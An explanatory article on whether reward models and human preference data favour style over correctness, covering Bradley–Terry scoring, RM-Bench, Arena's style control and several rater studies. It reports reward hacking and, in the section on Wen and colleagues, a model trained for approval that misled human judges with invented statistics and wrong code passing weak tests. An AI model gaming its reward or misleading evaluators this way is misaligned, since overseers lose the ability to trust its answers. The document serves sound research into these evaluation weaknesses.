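# Do reward models and human preference data value style apart from correctness?

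## What do reward models learn, and what would it mean for one to value style?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer to it and returns a single number, which should be higher when the answer is better. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers need it because for many requests nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the right answer, so someone has to say which they prefer, and a model can then learn from many such choices.

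But developers also use the same method on requests that have right answers, and people may prefer an answer partly for how it looks. A model trained on their choices can then learn to reward appearance as well as correctness, or appearance alone.

### From a request to a score

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A is polished but wrong. It opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs, puts key phrases in bold and says that trees release a special "autumn hormone" that turns the leaves red and purple, though no such hormone exists. Answer B correctly explains in two plain sentences that plants stop producing chlorophyll as daylight decreases, and that other pigments become visible once the green fades.

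Preference data consists of choices within pairs like this one. A rater sees both answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale. Developers commonly discard the strength of the choice and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, with no reason attached. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only had to be better than the other answer.

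How well the data reflects correctness depends on how raters had to check the responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, required their annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code before judging it. An annotator following those rules would probably catch the hormone error, but a rater with a minute and no search engine might well miss it.

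The reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Engineers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one score, and then train the whole thing so that chosen answers outscore rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

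Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A single score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A and A is ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31. If A is behind by 1, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the model toward reversing the order of the scores. That adjustment can rely on any difference between the answers, such as the length, the bold type, the cheerful opening or the hormone, because the formula doesn't single out truth. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give higher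 scores to features that tend to accompany the chosen answer. Where truth and polish usually occur together in the data, a model can fit most of the pairs by tracking either.

Some tasks allow a more direct signal. A program can check whether a maths answer matches the reference or whether code passes its tests, and developers can use the result as the reward. They can also train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from labels of "correct" and "incorrect" instead of from preferences. Goldfish poems can't be checked this way, and neither can the leaf question, which has a right answer but no easy automatic test for it. Much of what people ask chatbots is like the leaf question.

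Developers use the trained reward model to train the policy, the model that writes the answers, or to choose among its answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In rejection sampling, the policy writes ten to thirty or more answers per request, and developers train it further on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling also selects the highest-scoring answer, but it does so when the model is in use and doesn't change the policy.

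Picking the higher-scoring answer ignores how much higher it scored. FsfairX, an open reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tested on the leaf question, gave the polished wrong answer −3.0312 and the plain right one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.0156 means a 50.4% probability of preferring the wrong answer, which is close to a coin toss. But a system that returns the higher-scoring of these two answers would return the wrong one every time.

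A policy can also learn to exploit such a tilt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true one. The flaw is already present in the reward model, and hacking happens when training or selection exploits it. For example, a policy that starts opening with "Sure!" and bolding its nouns may raise its reward without getting any better at explaining leaves.

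Instead of using a trained scorer, developers sometimes prompt a language model to compare the two answers, which makes it an LLM judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats reward models and judges as two uses of a "preference model". Reward models score each answer, while judges give a verdict on the pair. Unlike a reward model, a judge comes with written instructions, but these can be awkward to follow. One influential prompt, which Lambert reprints, lists "level of detail" among the things to weigh and a few lines later rules out any influence from length.

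### Correctness and surface

An output has task correctness if it does what was asked, which can be checked against a test, a reference answer or the facts. Surface quality covers features of presentation that can change without affecting correctness, such as length, layout, tone, polish or prettiness. For example, the plain leaf answer would still be true if it gained bold type and a friendly opening.

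Style and correctness are easy to separate in the leaves example, but harder to separate in other cases. If someone asks for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, the form is part of the task. A function that passes every test but that no colleague can read is partly a failure, at least if a colleague has to maintain it. An explanation too muddled to follow does not explain much. Correctness also comes in degrees. A botanist might point out that many leaves produce new red pigment in autumn, so "become visible" is right only at the level of detail expected in a two-sentence answer.

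Length is the most troublesome feature because changing it can also change the content. For *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o summarise long answers to produce short versions. On general-knowledge questions, the correct answers averaged 351 tokens (word-pieces) in the detailed version and 40 in the short one. A summary that much shorter leaves out information as well as padding. A reader who wants to understand autumn could reasonably prefer the detailed answer even when both are true, and a reward model that scored that answer higher would be doing what its makers wanted.

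A higher score for good presentation is not a defect in itself. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style. A score needs explaining when it responds to presentation that doesn't help with the task, or when it favors a better-presented answer over a more accurate one.

Lambert notes that "value" in this literature can mean either a numerical estimate of future reward or a moral or ethical principle. Experiments on style need only a third, weaker sense, in which a reward model values polish if it tends to score polished outputs higher across many requests and wordings. This definition leaves open whether a reward model values anything in a fuller sense.

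### Correlation, cause and priority

Saying that a reward model "values style" can mean three different things. It can mean that scores rise with a surface feature across some set of answers, that scores rise when only that feature changes, or that the feature outweighs correctness, so that a polished wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

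Comparing the average scores of answers with and without bold type is an easy way to find a correlation, but it doesn't show that bold type affects the score. Answers with bold type may also come from stronger models and be right more often, in which case a reward model that doesn't respond to bold type at all would still score them higher on average. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of testing for sentiment on a collection where the negative texts happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. The comparison then mixes the effects of sentiment, typos and formatting.

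A causal claim calls for counterfactual pairs, two versions of one output that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. For the leaf question, one would take the plain true answer, add bold type, leave every word alone and score both versions. Reber and colleagues define the effect as an average over many such pairs:

effect = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

Researchers can easily add bold type by hand, but to change tone or complexity they usually ask a language model to rewrite the text, and language models also fix other flaws. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect on the score. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, unasked, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing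 only the two scores would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points.

They correct for this by rewriting twice. They had GPT-4o turn the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, then compared the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both had clean spelling, so the difference was zero, which is the correct result. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero no matter how many typos they added, while the simple comparison and the single rewrite both drifted.

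The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's stray changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature being tested rather than interact with it. The method also cannot settle what the feature is, since "make this longer" may add padding or information, depending on how the rewriter interprets it. Still, on several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much larger effects for length with the simple comparison than with double rewriting, and they suggest that some reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the measurement.

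Experimenters can hold correctness fixed more firmly when answers have a checkable result. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems. For each problem they took a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and an inflated version of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often a reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, with and without the inflation. If length alone has no effect, the two rates should match. Inflation can raise or lower the rate, and it lowered the rate in several newer reward models.

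None of this shows whether style beats truth. Bold type might add a little to every score and never enough to rescue a false answer. To test priority, an experimenter has to vary style and correctness together and set them against each other, as Liu and colleagues did in RM-Bench. They wrote every correct and every incorrect answer in three styles and compared all nine combinations:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with formatting |
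|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with formatting** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On Easy pairs, the right answer is also the more elaborate one. On Normal pairs, the two answers match in style. On Hard pairs, the wrong answer has the advantage in style, as in the leaf example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a popular open preference dataset and found that it ranked the right answer higher on 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so the model did worse than chance on Hard pairs.

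The Hard figure alone cannot show that style carries enormous weight in such a model. If the score gap between a right and a wrong answer is the sum of a bonus for being right and a bonus for style, the wrong answer wins whenever its style bonus is the larger. That can happen because the style bonus is big or because the bonus for being right is close to zero. Liu and colleagues give an example of the second case. A correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised it to 4.66. The clause therefore changed the score by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the error. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the final scores imply only a 54% preference for the longer false version over the correct one,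 so even a small style bonus was enough to exceed the bonus for being right.

Normal pairs help to distinguish a preference for style from a failure to notice errors, since both answers have the same style and a low score means that the model often misses the error. The model that Wang and colleagues trained got about three in ten of these pairs wrong, so it had both problems. Training with the Bradley–Terry objective does not always produce results this poor. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained with the same objective on more carefully checked data, scores 82.6% on RM-Bench as a whole, against 66.9% for Wang and colleagues' model.

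To learn whether a tendency belongs to the model or comes from people, researchers also need human judgements on the same counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. They report skew, the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If both favour the vaguer answer in half the pairs, for example, they could still disagree on every pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues' ideal is zero miscalibration and a skew close to the human one. Because that ideal is based on human choices, a reward model could meet it perfectly and still score the wrong answer about an autumn hormone above the correct one about chlorophyll, if most of the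 raters had preferred it too.

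## Do human raters prefer polished answers to correct ones?

Researchers can test whether people prefer polished answers to correct ones by planting errors in answers and asking raters to compare them. The result depends heavily on who the raters are and how carefully they check the answers.

### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions that need no specialist knowledge. Six kinds were about 100 words long. One was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The last two were factually correct but imitated English learners, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical mistakes. The other six kinds were versions of these at about 50 words. GPT-4 sometimes left out errors it was asked to include, so the researchers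 checked every answer by hand and edited where necessary.

The major errors were obvious. One answer about dealing with stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer to the same question gave sensible advice about sleep, exercise and friends.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. They also gave 200 of the comparisons to 20 "experts", who qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not by knowing the subject. They used GPT-4 as an LLM judge.

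They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Every kind of answer started at 1000.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
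| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies that the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time. Wu and Aji conclude that judges treated factual errors more leniently than shortness or bad grammar. This is true of the crowd, though the gap for grammar is only ten points, but not of the experts, who took 270 points off for major errors and 54 for bad grammar.

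The crowd's ratings could mean that people noticed the errors and didn't mind them, or that they never noticed. In a second round of the experiment, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955) almost equally. People probably missed the errors because they weren't checking for them, rather than noticing them and caring more about polish.

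Carelessness probably explains much of this. The crowd's choices agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and all the crowd's ratings stayed close to the starting value of 1000. Random clicking would pull every rating toward 1000, but it wouldn't favour long answers over short ones. The crowd still favoured longer answers, perhaps because anyone can see length at a glance.

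As in RM-Bench, though, the short answers also contained less information, and the experts took 133 points off for shortness too. The expert ratings are imprecise, since some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 expert comparisons.

### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what a single overall rating leaves out. They collected 900 outputs, mostly from language models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each output from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or getting facts wrong.

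The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. These estimates may understate how much people care about facts, because crowd workers also marked the errors, and they missed most of the factual ones.

To show this, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,500 outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if they knew little about the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew a lot about it. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs.

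| Instruction to the model | Outputs the crowd marked as having a factual error | Outputs the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the outputs became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The crowd found errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious outputs, and about an eleventh as often in authoritative ones. The workers' instructions had asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they weren't being asked to judge by tone.

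Difficult vocabulary had no such effect. The crowd marked factual errors in more of the outputs written in simple language than in technical language (5.1% against 4.4%), and so did the researchers (25.0% against 18.6%).

The experiment does not isolate the effect of tone, because the instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it. Cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Models told to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and the figures above exclude refusals. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who marked errors knew what they were looking for. Still, if the crowd workers had noticed errors equally well in every tone, they should have marked more errors in the authoritative outputs, but they marked fewer.

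Overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues do not determine whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, the only model in the comparison that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

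### Chatbot Arena and style control

Paid workers rating answers to other people's questions may be less careful than people who want answers to their own. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, collects votes from people who ask their own questions. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, votes, and then learns which models wrote them.

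Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model estimates one strength, β, for each chatbot and does not score individual answers.

By 2024 some of the results looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds a term for each of four surface features, namely the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

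P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how strongly the votes are associated with that difference. The fitting procedure chooses the strengths and γ values together to predict the actual votes as well as possible. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term can account for those wins, which lowers the model's estimated strength.

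The difference in a feature is relative to the total:

z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 20 and 40. The difference divided by the pair's total length is about 0.02 (20/1,020) for the first pair and about 0.33 (20/60) for the second. This fits how readers see them, since the first two answers look the same length, while one of the second two is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then normalised these values so that the γ coefficients for different features could be compared.

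| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the dominant style factor. If one unit of the normalised scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, the answer that is one unit longer wins about 56% of votes. The same advantage in lists gives just under 51%. When length is left out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists tend to be long.

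The adjustment moved some models a long way and left others where they were:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

A style feature with a small coefficient can still affect a particular model's rank. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, but adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Voters responded less to formatting than to length, but Opus seems to have differed from its rivals more in formatting than in length.

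LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Nobody tested whether lengthening an answer without changing its content changes the votes. In its example, a model answers a reasoning question by writing out its steps, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the effect of correctness. Estimating a separate strength for each model doesn't solve this, because a single model's longer answers may also be its better ones. Style control may therefore remove some real quality along with the effect of style. It may also miss some effects of style, because it can adjust only for features that someone has chosen to measure.

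### Tone, emoji and the Llama 4 entry

A later Arena analysis added two features that the first version left out, the number of emoji and the answer's tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness.

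These win rates have the same weakness as the earlier coefficients, as Arena acknowledges, because cheerful answers may also be better answers. They also don't adjust for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models tend to be more cheerful, that raises the win rate of cheerful answers. The accompanying regression, which separates the effect of tone from that of the model, still showed an advantage for positive answers. When the regression controlled for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

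The Llama 4 entry had already caused a dispute in April 2025, when users questioned whether the model on the leaderboard was the one Meta had released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the released version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

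The statement shows that Meta entered a model it had tuned to win votes. It doesn't specify which features Meta tuned, but the model's fall after the adjustment suggests that tone, emoji and formatting were part of its appeal. Neither the statement nor the adjustment shows whether the model's answers were less accurate than the released version's. Tuning for votes may also have been easier for some companies than for others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets developers overfit to the leaderboard.

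### How Arena ranks models now

Arena has kept the Bradley–Terry model and continued to add terms to it. In August 2025, however, the new leaderboard for search-based answers went back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The wording implies that style-controlled scores were by then the default for ordinary chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, so the pattern wasn't limited to the models of 2024.

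LMArena now also shows uncertainty by giving each model a rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied, so a model can move several places after a style adjustment without any clear change in its standing.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to how an answer looks. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons, and voters in these favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression for text, vision, search and documents (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In June 2026 it opened a separate leaderboard for agents, which carry out longer tasks. This leaderboard uses signs such as file downloads, retries and users' expressions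 of disapproval, so it doesn't rely on votes alone.

All these corrections change the ranking, not the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on Arena's public data, which includes a release of 140,000 conversations, therefore inherits any bias in the votes unless they make a similar adjustment. The same applies to data from similar sites. The French government's arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on conversations in French. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that its users may favour longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers when the information is about equally good, and that some may vote without reading both answers carefully. They describe this as a likely bias but don't estimate its size.

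### Training for approval

If people miss errors in persuasive answers, a model trained to win approval might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's answers before and after this training.

One task was reading comprehension, in which the model received a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements on this kind of task and once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was programming, in which a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, a stand-in for a hurried human check.

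Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the code. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program. The researchers asked them whether the output was correct, not whether they liked it, and paid them more for accurate judgments.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
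|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Judges also showed no drop in effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

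The trained model persuaded judges by seeming correct, not just by presenting its answers well. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistake. The trained model argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with invented statistics that judges found convincing. Its wrong programs were less tidy than before training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they often passed the few tests that judges wrote when they couldn't follow the code.

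Other researchers later examined the experiment's code and argued that the set-up had made the result nearly inevitable. On the reading task, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't tell a true answer from a plausible one. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, and in 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, that wasn't enough to answer the question. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except persuasiveness. The critics also found that about a third of the programming problems were missing part of their description when given to the model, and that a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense code.

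The critics then fixed the version that used Arena votes. They switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the whole passage, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore also have made a difference. The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions.

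The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and the team wanted a reward with that weakness. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, though the largest companies may be able to avoid this. They still regard the deception of the human judges as unintended, because they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

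The two sides disagree mainly about how typical the set-up is. The critics' fix to the set-up gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces an effect this large, at least when the reward model is given the evidence it needs, but it does not undermine the human measurements. People given three minutes and paid for accuracy accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, and a developer who relied on their approval would have thought the model had improved.

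### Correlation, cause or priority

Of these studies, only Wu and Aji's sets style directly against correctness, so only it tests whether raters put style first. Crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, which suggests that they put length ahead of correctness. The experts' ratings suggest the opposite. The study also gives some evidence that bad grammar itself lowers ratings, because the ungrammatical answers were factually correct. That evidence is limited because GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the versions may have differed in more than grammar.

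Hosking and colleagues come close to showing that assertiveness has a causal effect, but their instructions changed content as well as tone. Their evidence is clearest for an effect on how many errors people notice. They found only a correlation between assertiveness and overall ratings.

Arena's coefficients are also correlations, although they adjust for which model wrote the answer. They cover far more people and requests than the experiments do, but no one checked whether the winning answers were correct, so they can't show that style matters more to raters than correctness. The Llama 4 case shows only that a developer thought it was worth tuning a model to win votes.

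The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the claim that human approval can rise considerably while correctness stays the same. It doesn't directly test whether raters prefer polished answers, because it doesn't isolate any surface feature and its judges were not stating a preference.

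## Do reward models favour style more than the people they learn from?

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and reward models judge the same counterfactual pairs for five features common in chatbot prose. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, though the rate varied widely by feature. The models mostly agreed with people about lists but disagreed with them more often than not about jargon and vagueness.

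### Five features, one at a time

The features are length, structure (bullet points and numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and flattering them) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For the first three, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated 100 questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, because scientific questions need specific answers.

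GPT-4o produced the pairs using the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, first adding more of the feature to its own answer and then removing it. One example contrasts a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with a jargon version in which physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Four open reward models, all trained on the same early public preference dataset from the company Skywork, scored the pairs. People recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, supplied the human votes and could call a tie. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers voted on those instead.

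| Feature | Reward models choosing the version with more of it | People choosing it | Models in conflict with the human majority | All three voters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | a little below people | about 50% | 40.6% | 22% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 57% |

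The last column is calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, and it excludes pairs with ties or fully split votes. In the column before it, the figure for length is the highest value consistent with the overall average. With 100 pairs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

The reward models and people both chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. Some of their agreement is expected by chance, because two judges who each independently pick the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The models and people disagreed slightly less often than that.

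The reward models picked the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favour jargon. People disliked it and picked it about one time in five. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with people no less often than that. The models seem not to have learned people's dislike of jargon.

For length, the gap in overall rates is large, at 60% for the reward models and 34% for the human voters. But on pairs with a clear majority, all three voters agreed only 16% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses, although the option of a tie makes unanimity somewhat rarer. Three different voters would often have produced a different majority, so much of the pair-by-pair conflict on length and sycophancy may be noise in the human votes. Noise doesn't explain the gap in overall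 rates, because random voting would pull the human share toward 50%, and it was only 34%.

The voters agreed most about vagueness, but they belonged to the research team and knew what the experiment was testing. The two versions in the published example also differ in format. The specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". These reward models chose structured answers about nine times in ten, so the list format could explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

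### Which people?

These reward models learned from different people than the Prolific voters, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often each feature appeared in the chosen and rejected answers of 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

The training data leaned slightly toward jargon, but the trained models leaned slightly away from it when jargon was the only difference. By these shares, the models were much closer to their training labels than to the new voters. The two kinds of pair aren't strictly comparable, because in ordinary data an answer full of technical terms may also be better informed, while in the rewritten pairs the jargon adds nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also made it more noticeable to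 voters.

On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer had and whether it was chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, across the five features. The signs matter more than the sizes. More of a feature tended to raise a model's score and slightly lower an answer's chances with people. But the human average combines structure, which people liked a lot, with jargon, which they didn't, so −0.12 shouldn't be read as a general human distaste for style.

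A plausible explanation is that the reward models learned from data in which these features were mildly useful clues, and kept using them where they were no longer useful. The counts alone can't establish this, because they show only that structure was an available clue and jargon a weak one, not that removing these clues would have changed the models.

### LLM judges have a different profile

The same experiment also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The researchers asked each one which answer was better, without giving it any criteria. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did. A developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge may therefore replace one bias with another.

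In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), which introduced SOS-Bench, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found a related problem with models used as judges. The judges' preferences among chatbots did not correlate with the chatbots' measured safety, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers concluded that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The judges they used are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

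### When the wrong answer is better dressed

None of the pairs in that experiment contained a planted error, so it can't show whether style outweighs correctness. RM-Bench tests this with its Hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would be about equally accurate on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, however good it was at detecting errors. One whose scores depended only on style would get 100% on Easy pairs, about 50% on Normal pairs and 0% on Hard pairs. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore measures how often style changes which response the model scores higher.

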